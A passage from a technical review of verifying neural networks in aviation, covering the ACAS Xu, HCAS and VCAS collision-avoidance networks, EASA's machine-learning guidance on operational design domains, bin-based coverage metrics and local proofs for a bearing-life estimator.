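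Jia and Rinard had proposed this kind of exhaustive check in 2021. They put a rounding step in front of the network so that only grid states could reach it. Checking all 860,672 states took less than a second, while ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 171 seconds to check property 9 alone on the larger of their two networks. Exhaustive checking also avoids the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic if engineers run it on the deployed implementation. The German researchers measured their systems on a workstation, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer.

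The memory savings are less impressive than they look because *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares the two systems with the full ACAS Xu table, which takes 4 GiB, has far more states and stores a score for every advisory. The new systems store only the best advisory. At one byte per state, a plain list of best advisories would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the hybrid system in both cases. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, smaller than its plain list, but the HCAS networks alone are larger than the HCAS list. The case for the hybrid design therefore depends on how it performs on much larger tables.

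Dropping the scores also limits the situations the system can handle. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that ACAS X uses the scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders. The HCAS and VCAS grids describe encounters with a single intruder.

### Between the grid states

The 2026 guarantee applies only to the grid states. An aircraft is almost never exactly in one of these states, so the system rounds the measured state to the nearest one. In HCAS, neighbouring grid directions are 9 degrees apart, and the three largest grid distances are 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet. The system treats an intruder at 43,900 feet as if it were at 40,000. Rounding can also shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, a sideways error of about 3,100 feet at a distance of 40,000 feet and 80 feet at 1,000 feet.

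Rounding makes the networks' behaviour between grid states irrelevant. The sources disagree about how the original system reads its table, which determines whether the rounded advisory is the right one. Boniol and colleagues say that ACAS Xu uses the nearest entry, and Julian and Kochenderfer say the same of their own tables. If so, the hybrid system matches the original at every state inside the grid's limits. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the original table-based implementations interpolate, blending the scores of neighbouring entries.

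Using the nearest table entry and interpolating between entries can give different advisories. Suppose that higher scores are better and that grid state A scores 10 for "clear of conflict" and 9 for "strong left", while its neighbour B scores 2 and 8. For an aircraft 40% of the way from A to B, the nearest entry is A, so the advisory is "clear of conflict". Interpolation gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for "clear of conflict" and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6 for "strong left", so the advisory is "strong left".

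The box method proves agreement over continuous regions and doesn't need rounding, but Damour and colleagues applied it to only one slice, a small part of the range of ACAS Xu. So far, the guarantee for the two simplified systems, HCAS and VCAS, covers the whole grid but only at separate points. The German researchers leave a continuous guarantee for these systems to future work.

### Beyond the limits of the grid

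The HCAS and VCAS grids are also much smaller than an aircraft's operating envelope, the full set of conditions in which it may fly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares them with the standards for ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard covers 0 to 600 knots. It covers distances up to 56,000 feet, but the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters. VCAS covers vertical speeds up to 6,000 feet per minute, but the design maximum is 10,000.

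These differences affect how much time the system has. Two HCAS aircraft flying straight at each other close at 400 feet per second and take 140 seconds to cover 56,000 feet. At the standard's maximum closing speed of about 2,025 feet per second, they would take about 28 seconds. The researchers estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu range would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They call their results a demonstration of the method on a reduced system, which is a fair description because the results do not cover the entire operating envelope.

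What happens to an input beyond the limits depends on the program. In the 2026 design, a configuration file lists the minimum, maximum and step size of each input. According to the paper, a range check against this file can detect any state outside the limits. The paper leaves the response to the surrounding system without specifying what it should be.

The nearest-state rule would be unusable on a real aircraft, either with or without a strict range check. Without the check, it would return an advisory even for states outside the grid's range. It would treat an intruder at 80,000 feet as one at 56,000 feet, and an aircraft flying at 900 feet per second as one flying at 200, the only speed on the grid. With the check, the system would reject any speed other than exactly 200.

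Julian and Kochenderfer's simplified horizontal system treats such inputs differently. Its τ can reach 80 seconds, but it has no network for values above 60. It rounds τ down to the nearest available value, so at 75 seconds it uses the 60-second network. Rounding down also affects values inside the limits. At 55 seconds, the system uses the 40-second network and treats the encounter as more urgent than it is, whereas the nearest-state rule would choose the 60-second network.

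Jia and Rinard round speeds to the nearest multiple of 50 with a formula that has no upper limit. A speed of 260 feet per second becomes 250, which isn't in their table, so the network receives an input that the exhaustive check didn't cover. For distance, they look up the rounded value in a stored list with one entry for every 5 feet. An intruder at 70,000 feet would need entry 14,000, but a list that ends at 56,000 feet has only about 11,200 entries. The three programs use similar tables, but an input outside the limits could produce an advisory for a different state, an unchecked network output or a lookup with no entry.

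### Whether the advisories prevent collisions

Even if a network agrees perfectly with the table, the table might fail to keep aircraft apart. The table gives the best average result under a model of how aircraft move, balancing collision risk against unnecessary alerts. In the HCAS model, an intruder turns at its maximum rate in one particular direction with a probability of 0.25 each second. Ten such seconds in a row have a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, so an encounter that requires them has little influence on the table's scores. But a real pilot who has decided to turn may well keep turning for ten seconds.

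To find out whether a collision is possible, researchers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so the next input. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for their simplified networks. They divided the state space into small cells and began with all the cells in which an encounter could start. For each cell, a verifier found every advisory that the network might give. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the process until the set of reachable cells stopped changing or included a near midair collision, which they define as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

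The vertical system remained safe against an intruder in level flight when the own aircraft's acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not at 6. The horizontal system kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart if the own aircraft turned exactly as advised and the intruder flew straight. The proof failed with slightly looser limits on the turn rates. Networks retrained to alert more often tolerated a turn-rate deviation of 0.2 degrees per second.

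The method deliberately overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a proof can fail even when no collision is possible. Julian and Kochenderfer's initial attempts, with both aircraft at the same speed, could not establish safety. Their successful proof used an intruder speed of 185 feet per second. The German researchers' 2026 HCAS configuration has both aircraft flying at 200 feet per second, so that proof wouldn't cover it even if the networks were the same.

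Near midair collisions also became reachable when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a pilot using the vertical system to respond up to three seconds late. The network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory. Preventing a second reversal solved the problem. Pilot delay isn't one of the system's inputs, so an ODD consisting only of input ranges omits it. Some earlier ODDs for the same use case include the pilot's reaction time.

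Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of the early ACAS Xu networks, for which Reluplex had proved most of its properties. They worked backwards from unsafe states on a grid to find which earlier states could lead to them, and found encounters in which the networks fail to keep the aircraft safely apart.

One encounter in their paper shows how this kind of danger can develop from a series of plausible advisories. The intruder approaches from almost directly behind. The networks advise "weak right" each second until τ falls to 7 seconds, when they advise "strong right". Over 11 seconds, the distance between the aircraft shrinks from 4,208 to 1,787 feet. The relative heading changes only by the own aircraft's turn rate, so the intruder is flying straight and the own aircraft is following each advisory immediately.

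None of this contradicts the 2017 proofs, which concern single advisories in limited regions. A hybrid design that used the table's advisory wherever the networks' differed would remove failures caused by compression alone, but not failures that the table shares. Finding the shared failures requires a closed-loop analysis of the table itself. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, which looked for regions of an ACAS X table where collisions cannot occur.

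## Aviation guidance: showing that a declared domain is fully covered

The HCAS and VCAS networks replace a table, so their developers could list every state that matters. Most learned components in aircraft have no such table, so their developers have to declare an operational design domain and then show that their evidence covers all of it. EASA, the European regulator, set out what this involves in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in April 2024. The paper is guidance, not law. It lists numbered objectives that EASA expects to ask applicants (companies seeking approval for a product) to meet, and suggests ways of meeting many of them.

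### From the system's domain to the component's

Under objective CO-04, the applicant describes how people will operate the whole system and defines its operational domain (OD). Under objective DA-03, the applicant then defines the parameters of the ODD for the "AI/ML constituent", meaning the learned component and the processing before and after it. The applicant must trace these parameters back to the OD where the two correspond.

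Both the parameters and their ranges can change at this step. The OD of a camera-based landing aid might include weather and time of day, while the component's ODD adds brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration. A range in the ODD can be narrower than in the OD, for example if the component works only in better weather. Occasionally it is wider, which can improve the network's performance. The range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another.

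EASA allows applicants to limit the ODD to the part of the OD where the network performs well enough. The ODD therefore depends partly on how well the network performs, much as the shape of a verified domain depends partly on what verifiers can handle. An applicant whose network does badly in heavy rain can remove heavy rain from the ODD. But if heavy rain stays in the OD, the aircraft will still fly in it, and another part of the system has to take over.

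The agency's definition of an ODD also includes the distribution of each parameter, meaning how often each value occurs. An aircraft can therefore leave the ODD while every parameter stays within its range. This would happen if an airline that flies mostly at night used a landing aid designed for occasional night landings. A proof over the full range of lighting would still hold, but an error rate measured on the original mix of landings might not.

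### What the applicant has to show

These objectives are the most relevant to coverage:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DM-08 | Confirm that the defined ODD and the data sets are appropriate | "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" |
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Statistical learning theory, or a large test set |
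| LM-10 | "perform requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour" | Tests, with an analysis of whether they cover every requirement |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole ODD | Test cases with expected disturbances, such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, including inputs from outside the training distribution |
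| LM-16 | "confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete" | Performance results covering "all pairs of ODD parameters", and stability over the whole ODD |
| EXP-05 | Enable the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD | None given |

DM-08 calls for test data that are complete and representative. A complete data set covers the entire ODD at the level of detail the applicant specifies. A representative data set has a distribution similar to that of the inputs in service. Suppose a landing aid must work at ten airports by day and night, and 5% of landings happen at night. A set of 20 images, one for each combination of airport and day or night, is complete but not representative, because half the images show night. A random sample of 100 landings is roughly representative, but it contains only about five night landings and so misses at least half the airports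 at night.

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the input space into hypercubes (boxes in any number of dimensions) and counting the data points in each. It suggests checking representativeness with statistical tests on parameters such as altitude or image brightness, but warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

Objective LM-04 concerns generalisation, the ability to perform well on inputs that were not in the training data. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's error in development and its expected error in service, with a stated probability. The agency gives this bound as an example:

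gap < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of network, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With a million examples, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.23, so a network with a 1% error rate in training could have an error rate of up to 24% in service. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and mentions an alternative based on a large, separate test set. With 100,000 independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between measured and expected error to about 0.005 at the same confidence.

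Even a tight bound limits only the average error. A network that is always wrong in conditions that occur on 0.1% of flights can still have an overall error rate of 0.1%. The bound also assumes that inputs in service follow the same distribution as the data.

The definition of stability is closer to the kind of claim a proof establishes. A model is stable if any two inputs that differ by less than one threshold produce outputs that differ by less than another. Under LM-12, this should be shown across the whole ODD, but the suggested evidence is a set of test cases, which cannot establish a claim about every input. Under LM-13, EASA describes formal methods as promising but says that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

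Objective EXP-05 requires monitoring both the range and the distribution of inputs. A monitor can check a single input against a range, but it can detect a change in distribution only after the network has processed many inputs.

### Later drafts and the industry standard

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present to take over, the system itself has to respond when it leaves its ODD. Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned in the agency's current roadmap. The agency has drafted formal rules separately, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

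The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on how to develop and certify aircraft products that use AI. It was a draft in February 2023, and the committee was still working on it in April 2024. EASA expects to refine some of its suggested evidence as the standard progresses, including the evidence for data quality.

### Classes of data inside and outside the domain

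Some of the ideas behind the standard are public. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes its approach as one of the standard's cornerstones. The paper defines an ODD by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often the values occur, whereas road vehicle engineers usually develop an ODD from driving scenarios. Some parameters describe the environment, such as air temperature, and others describe the aircraft, such as altitude. A third group covers the health of the system, for example whether the component has to keep working after a sensor fails.

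The paper's example is a component used during takeoff, with an ODD that covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few data from runways below sea level to train a network, so the network's ODD starts at 0 feet, and the rest of the component has to handle altitudes below that. The researchers draw the ODD as an irregular pentagon instead of a box. They leave out the box's corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet because no runway is that high.

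They then sort the data that the network might receive into classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example for the takeoff network |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
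| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | An altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing from its definition | A takeoff in much warmer air than in the training data |

EASA uses some of these terms differently. It calls any rare value an edge case, wherever the value lies in the range. Kaakai and colleagues count Mach 0 as an edge case, but EASA does not, because every takeoff begins at that speed. Applicants who report testing "edge cases" need to say which definition they mean.

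Novelty data are the most troublesome class. Mach number is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound, which rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air. A network that receives only Mach number and altitude can't detect this effect. In the example, warm air turns Mach 0.3 into Mach 0.225. This exaggerates the effect, because the absolute temperature would have to rise by 78%. But warming from −13 to 7 °C would still reduce Mach 0.3 to 0.289.

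A runtime monitor may be unable to recognise novelty data because, as Kaakai and colleagues point out, developers who knew how to detect such data would have made the relevant feature a parameter. A proof has the same weakness. For example, a verifier can show that the output meets its requirement for every combination of Mach number and altitude within given ranges. The proof remains valid in hot air, but if the correct output also depends on temperature, a requirement that omits temperature may be wrong there.

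Inliers cause a similar problem. If an aircraft is at 20,000 feet but the network receives an altitude of 2,000 feet, the proof covers only the incorrect altitude. The researchers suggest detecting inliers by comparing inputs from independent sources.

Outliers can show that the ODD itself is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the component would need to cover speeds up to about Mach 0.5. The developers can exclude cargo aircraft or extend the ODD, and an extension would need new data and new proofs.

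### Dividing the domain into bins

In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues noted that aviation standards had no process for verifying that an ODD is covered. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose one. An earlier project by the regulator and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, ForMuLA, had divided an ODD into parts and checked by eye whether each contained enough data. The new method replaces that judgement with a count, in five steps:

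1. **Grouping.** Engineers combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this doesn't hide differences that matter for safety.
2. **Dependency analysis.** They identify relations between parameters and separate those that follow from physics from those estimated from data.
3. **Constraints.** They remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. **Binning.** They divide each parameter's range into intervals called bins, with smaller bins where the parameter matters more for safety.
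5. **Coverage testing.** They count how many of the remaining combinations contain at least one data point from a simulated or real scenario.

The result is the coverage ratio:

r = covered combinations / all remaining combinations

Coverage is sufficient only if r equals 1. Rare combinations count as much as common ones, so knowing their probabilities doesn't reduce the work. Engineers may leave out very unlikely combinations only if the certification authority agrees.

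The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS (called VCAS in the previous section). Its few variables needed no grouping. They divided relative altitude, from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, into 100 bins; each aircraft's vertical speed, from −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute, into 32 bins; and time to closest approach, from 0 to 60 seconds, into 60 bins. With nine possible previous advisories, this gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

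They then used one bin for all nine previous advisories and one for the intruder's vertical speed, which was fixed in their scenarios. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations, a reduction of 99.7%.

Two physical constraints reduced the number further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in time. With the intruder in level flight, the altitude difference can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near midair collision requires a vertical separation of 100 feet or less, so the largest relevant difference at time τ is:

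h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

With 10 seconds left, this limit is 633 feet, so an intruder 1,000 feet above is irrelevant. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range matters. The second constraint removes encounters where the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the intruder is above and the own aircraft is descending.

Together, the constraints reduced the 192,000 combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416. The second constraint removed half of the combinations, and the altitude limit then removed about a fifth of the remaining 96,000.

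### What the reductions leave out

Stefani and colleagues state that the constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. This claim is convincing for the altitude limit, which allows for the fastest possible approach, but less so for the exclusion of aircraft that are moving apart, because a wrong advisory could bring them together again. Suppose the intruder is 400 feet above, the own aircraft is descending slowly, and 20 seconds remain. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the own aircraft could gain about 400 feet and reach the intruder's altitude. This state is within the altitude limit, but the second constraint removes it because the aircraft are moving apart.

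The much larger reduction made before the constraints were applied has no physical basis. The researchers justify using a single bin for the previous advisory by saying that this variable keeps advice consistent and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But inconsistent advice can be dangerous. Julian and Kochenderfer found that near midair collisions became reachable when the network kept reversing its advice to a pilot who was slow to respond.

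The VCAS version in the previous section also has nine networks, presumably one for each previous advisory. If the tested system works the same way, a combination can count as covered when only one of the nine networks has been run on a single data point.

### How much the existing data covered

For test data, the researchers used 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, which they had not designed to demonstrate coverage. These rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the constraints reduced the number of combinations to 76,416, the rows covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. There were about 26 times as many rows as remaining combinations, but simulated flights tend to pass through the same regions repeatedly.

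The analysis program also lists every missing combination, 74,415 in this case. Engineers can use each one to set up and run a new scenario, then add the results and repeat the count until no combinations are missing. The list is probably the method's most useful product, because it shows where evidence is lacking.

This criterion is stricter than the one suggested for LM-16, which mentions only pairs of parameters. For VerticalCAS, covering every pair means covering each combination of altitude and time, altitude and vertical speed, and vertical speed and time. Before the constraints are applied, 6,000 well-chosen points are enough to cover every pair, while covering every three-way combination takes 192,000. Pairwise testing could easily miss a fault that appears only at one combination of altitude, vertical speed and time.

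A follow-up paper from August 2026, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examines representativeness. It again uses 1.97 million rows of simulation data, but its ODD for VCAS covers altitude differences of up to 2,800 feet instead of 1,500, and times up to 40 seconds instead of 60. It counts bins for one parameter at a time and finds far higher coverage, with 100% for time, 89.65% for altitude and 64.35% for the own aircraft's vertical speed.

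A dataset can cover each parameter well but cover very few combinations of parameters. On a grid of 100 by 100 bins, 100 points along the diagonal cover every row and every column but only 1% of the cells.

The follow-up also compares the data with a target distribution for each parameter. If p is the target share of a bin and q is its share of the data, the paper uses two measures:

- Kullback–Leibler divergence: D = Σ p · log(p/q)
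- Cramér's V: V = √[Σ (q − p)²/p]

D and V are both 0 when the distributions match. A D of 0.5 or more, or a V of 0.4 or more, counts as a failure. The researchers chose these thresholds because EASA sets none. They rejected the chi-squared test, which EASA suggests, because with so much data even negligible differences were statistically significant.

Relative altitude failed on D (1.04) but rated as good on V (0.17). This disagreement probably comes from an error in calculating V. For small differences, D is about half of V squared, so the reported D of 0.0236 for distance in HCAS implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the reported 0.0212. An extra division by the square root of one less than the number of bins, about 9.95, would explain this. Without that division, V for relative altitude would be about 1.7, and relative altitude would fail on both measures.

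The failure may still be due as much to the target as to the data. The simulated aircraft mostly stayed within 500 feet of each other's altitude, while the target was a broad normal distribution that the researchers had assumed based on expert knowledge. With real flight data, they could have checked that assumption.

Many of the rows lay outside the declared ODD. For VCAS, the time values in the data covered a range almost four times as wide as the declared one, including moments after the closest approach. Such rows make a data set larger without increasing its coverage of the ODD.

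### Why one test in a bin proves so little

A bin counts as covered after a single data point, whatever the network does elsewhere in the bin. A small network shows how much this can miss. Let a bin be the interval from 0 to 1, let the property require an output above 0, and let the network be:

k(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.8) + 40·max(0, x − 0.9)

The output is 1 at the start, middle and end of the bin, but it falls to −1 at x = 0.9, and the property fails everywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. A test at x = 0.5 passes, and the bin counts as "covered". Ten tests at random points would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing the fault.

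Stefani and colleagues agree that coverage is "necessary but not sufficient for safety". They draw on a model from conventional software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these conditions. They also note that similar inputs may lead to very different states inside a network, which counting input bins cannot detect.

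A network may behave correctly in a bin that nobody has tested, so coverage is necessary only for showing that it does.

For VerticalCAS, coverage in this sense would take almost no time to achieve. This would only require running a network on one point in each of the 76,416 combinations, and Jia and Rinard exhaustively checked a much larger grid in less than a second. Simulating complete encounters takes longer, but it also shows whether the aircraft stay apart. A coverage ratio of 1 therefore means little unless the applicant also states what they ran in each bin and what counted as a pass.

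### Running a verifier on each bin

Each bin is a box, the kind of domain that most verifiers accept, so the bins would suit a verifier, although Stefani and colleagues did not run one on them. For the small network above, a sound and complete verifier would return a counterexample, such as x = 0.9. If it instead returned a proof for a bin, the property would hold at every point in that bin. Proofs for every bin, though each is "limited to local evaluations", would together cover all the combinations that remained after the constraints, provided that the bins left no gaps.

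The coverage ratio would then be based on proved bins instead of visited ones. An incomplete verifier would leave some bins undecided, and engineers could split these or handle them by other means, as in the hybrid designs for ACAS Xu. Engineers would no longer need representative data for the proved bins, but they would still need to know how often aircraft enter the bins where the property fails.

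Each bin also needs a property to prove, which could be that the advisory is consistent with the lookup table, as Damour and colleagues required. The total proof time depends on which variables the engineers have merged. With nine networks, 76,416 bins would require 687,744 proofs, which would take about 19 hours at a tenth of a second each. Restoring the 32 bins for the intruder's vertical speed would raise this to more than 25 days, and a climbing or descending intruder would also make more altitudes relevant.

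The constraints matter more for a proof than for a test plan. In service, the network will still receive inputs from the combinations that engineers have removed. In the simulation data, 4,454 of the 6,455 combinations visited (69%) were ones the engineers had removed. A monitor that checks only the range of each parameter would accept these inputs as within the ODD, although no proof covered them. The engineers could extend the proofs to the removed combinations or make the monitor apply the same constraints.

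The proofs would also have to apply to the software in the aircraft. Under objective IMP-06, applicants must verify that converting the network for its target computer has preserved its properties. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods, and also mentions rerunning the same test data and obtaining the same results. Under objective IMP-07, EASA asks applicants to assess differences in hardware and software, including mathematical libraries. These are among the differences that Szász and colleagues exploited to mislead verifiers.

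All of this works for VerticalCAS because its ODD parameters are also the network's inputs. For a camera network, a bin might stand for "dusk, light rain, 500 to 600 feet from the runway". Engineers can photograph one such scene and count the bin as covered, but the bin's limits don't give a verifier any limits on the pixel values.

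## A bearing-life estimator: proofs around sample points

EASA and Collins Aerospace used a bearing-life estimator as the worked example in their ForMuLA project (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. It falls between VerticalCAS and a camera network because its inputs are measurements with physical limits, as in VerticalCAS, but there are far too many for engineers to cover every combination of bins.

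### From recordings to input limits

The network makes its estimate from a time window of sensor readings, taken at several successive moments. Ladner and colleagues, whose competition includes the estimator as a benchmark, note that the inputs may also describe the flight phase, the mission and the environment. Ten sensor readings at each of 20 time steps would make 200 inputs before any of these are added.

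In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) publicly released the networks, test data and properties. The three networks differ in size and number of inputs. All are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at successive positions in the data. The developers trained them on the same recordings of a component wearing out in flight.

The ODD includes different mission patterns and operating environments. A verifier can hold such a condition fixed if it is one of the network's inputs, but a condition like "hot climate" sets no definite limits on a sensor reading at the seventh time step. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) instead replace each global property with a "representative set of local properties", each defined around one recorded window from the test data. The input limits come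 from these recordings, so the ODD affects the proofs only through the choice of recordings.

### What the properties require

The benchmark has three types of property:

| Property | Input region | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A recorded window in which 2 to 16 values may vary by 5% to 40% | The estimate stays within set limits |
| Monotonicity | A recorded window with values shifted in one direction by 5% to 20% | The estimate does not move the wrong way |
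| If-then | Chosen ranges for the inputs | The estimate lies in an expected range |

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes stability as a single number that a verifier can maximise. For a network with one output, a sample X and permitted limits l and u, it is:

g(Z) = max(f(Z) − u, l − f(Z))

The property holds if g(Z) is at most 0 for every input Z in the region. If the limits are 90 and 110 hours and the network outputs 113 for some Z, then g(Z) is 3 and Z is a counterexample. In Ducoffe's illustration, the region extends 5% of the sample's value in each direction, so a reading of 100 can vary by 5 and a reading of 0 cannot vary.

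A stable estimate can still be wrong. If a bearing has 20 hours left and the network estimates 200, the network passes as long as it estimates about 200 for every similar window. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) avoids this problem for a turbofan engine life estimator by setting the limits 10 units above and below the engine's actual remaining life.

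If-then properties can also catch wrong estimates. An engineer might require an estimate below 50 hours whenever certain readings are in ranges typical of severe wear. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) gives an example of such range-based checks from another Collins study, of a Boeing collision avoidance network. The checks showed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as the researchers expected, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

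### Monotonicity over a range

Bearings don't recover from wear, so the estimate should never rise as the signs of wear increase. Over a domain D, this means:

**for all x and x′ in D, if x′ shows at least as much wear as x and is otherwise identical, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).**

This claim compares the network's outputs for two inputs that can both vary, unlike the claims in earlier sections. The competition's original property format could not express a claim that uses the same network twice. Ladner and colleagues report that its successor, VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks in one claim.

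Fixing x at a recorded window avoids the difficulty, because f(x) is then a known number and the verifier only has to show that f(x′) never exceeds it. But this local version is weaker, even when the regions cover the whole range of interest. Consider an estimator with one wear indicator v, which runs from 0 to 1:

h(v) = 100 − 50·max(0, v − 0.2) + 80·max(0, v − 0.8)

The estimate falls from 100 hours at v = 0.2 to 70 at v = 0.8, then rises to 76 at v = 1. Suppose the recorded samples are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and a verifier checks upward shifts of up to 0.2 from each. The estimates at the samples are 100, 95, 85 and 75 hours, and no shifted estimate exceeds the one at its own sample, so all four proofs succeed. Together their regions cover everything from 0.1 to 0.9. Yet the estimate rises from 70 to 73 hours between 0.8 and 0.9, which could lead a maintenance crew to postpone replacing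 a badly worn bearing. The same check would have failed for a sample at 0.8, because upward shifts from there raise the estimate.

When a property concerns one input at a time, proofs for adjoining bins together establish it across all of those bins. Proofs of monotonicity relative to separate samples do not combine this way.

### Settling each property

Kirov and colleagues combine two methods. Abstract interpretation, like the interval calculation in the first section, calculates limits on the output for a whole region at once, so it may fail to prove a property that is true. Simulation-based falsification runs the network on inputs from the region to look for a counterexample. Using both leaves fewer regions undecided than using either alone.

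They ran the checks with an existing neural network verifier and report that the numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. Cofer lists α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet among the tools suited to this kind of work. EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks and more inputs. These findings concern feasibility and do not include a pass rate for the estimator.

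### How little of the input space the regions fill

The volume of a box is the product of its widths, so it shrinks rapidly as the number of inputs grows. Take a unit cube with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, where every input runs from 0 to 1. A box of half-width 0.1 has a width of 0.2 in each direction and fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. With 60,000 such boxes, the total is at most:

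60,000 × 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴³

The true figure is lower if boxes overlap or extend beyond the cube. Making the boxes moderately wider hardly helps, because 60,000 equal boxes could fill the cube only if each spanned at least 98.6% of the range of every input.

The estimator's stability regions are even smaller in this sense. At most 16 inputs vary while the others keep their recorded values, so the regions have no volume in the full input space, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Coverage of the inputs that vary also differs enormously. If the percentages refer to each input's full range, varying two inputs by 40% either way covers up to 64% of their combinations, but varying 16 inputs by 5% either way covers at most a fraction of 10⁻¹⁶.

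### Whether real inputs fall inside the regions

Volume may be the wrong measure, because most points in the cube could never occur. Successive readings from a bearing tend to be similar, and several sensors may respond to the same wear. Cofer says real inputs are concentrated on a "lower-dimensional manifold", a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. If four quantities (wear, load, speed and temperature) determined all 200 readings in the earlier example, engineers could divide each quantity's range into five parts and have only 625 combinations to cover.

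This reply is plausible, but it is a claim about data and needs its own evidence. The most direct test is to take recordings that were not used to place the regions and count how many fall inside one. If 3,000 independent recordings all fell inside, the developers could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of inputs under the same conditions fall outside every region. But windows from the same flight resemble each other, so 3,000 windows from ten flights would be much weaker evidence.

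The benchmark's stability regions would almost certainly fail this test. A new window would have to match a recorded one exactly in every reading except the 2 to 16 that may vary, which will practically never happen with real sensors. The stability proofs therefore cover almost none of the inputs the estimator will receive in service. They are still more useful than ordinary tests, because each one rules out a failure for infinitely many variations of a recording. But applying them to the next flight is an extrapolation.

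Developers would also have to show that unusual bearings produce inputs in the same regions. A new kind of damage or a faulty sensor could cause combinations of readings that never appeared in the training data, and maintenance crews particularly need to find worn bearings with unfamiliar symptoms. Recordings of healthy bearings, however many, can't show where the inputs from unusual bearings would fall.

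Cofer distinguishes a network's stability around training points from its generalisation between them and its robustness near the boundary of the ODD. Proofs around samples mainly address stability. For the space between samples, one of his suggestions is to bound the output using the network's gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes. If the estimate can change by at most 50 hours per unit of distance, then at a point 0.1 from the nearest sample it differs from the estimate at that sample by at most 5 hours. When the network has hundreds of input variables, the nearest sample may be much further away, and the bound is then too loose to be useful.

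### Choosing the sample points

The benchmark's script picks points at random from the test data, so common conditions get most of the proofs. If 2% of the windows come from bearings close to failure, 50 random picks have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of those windows.

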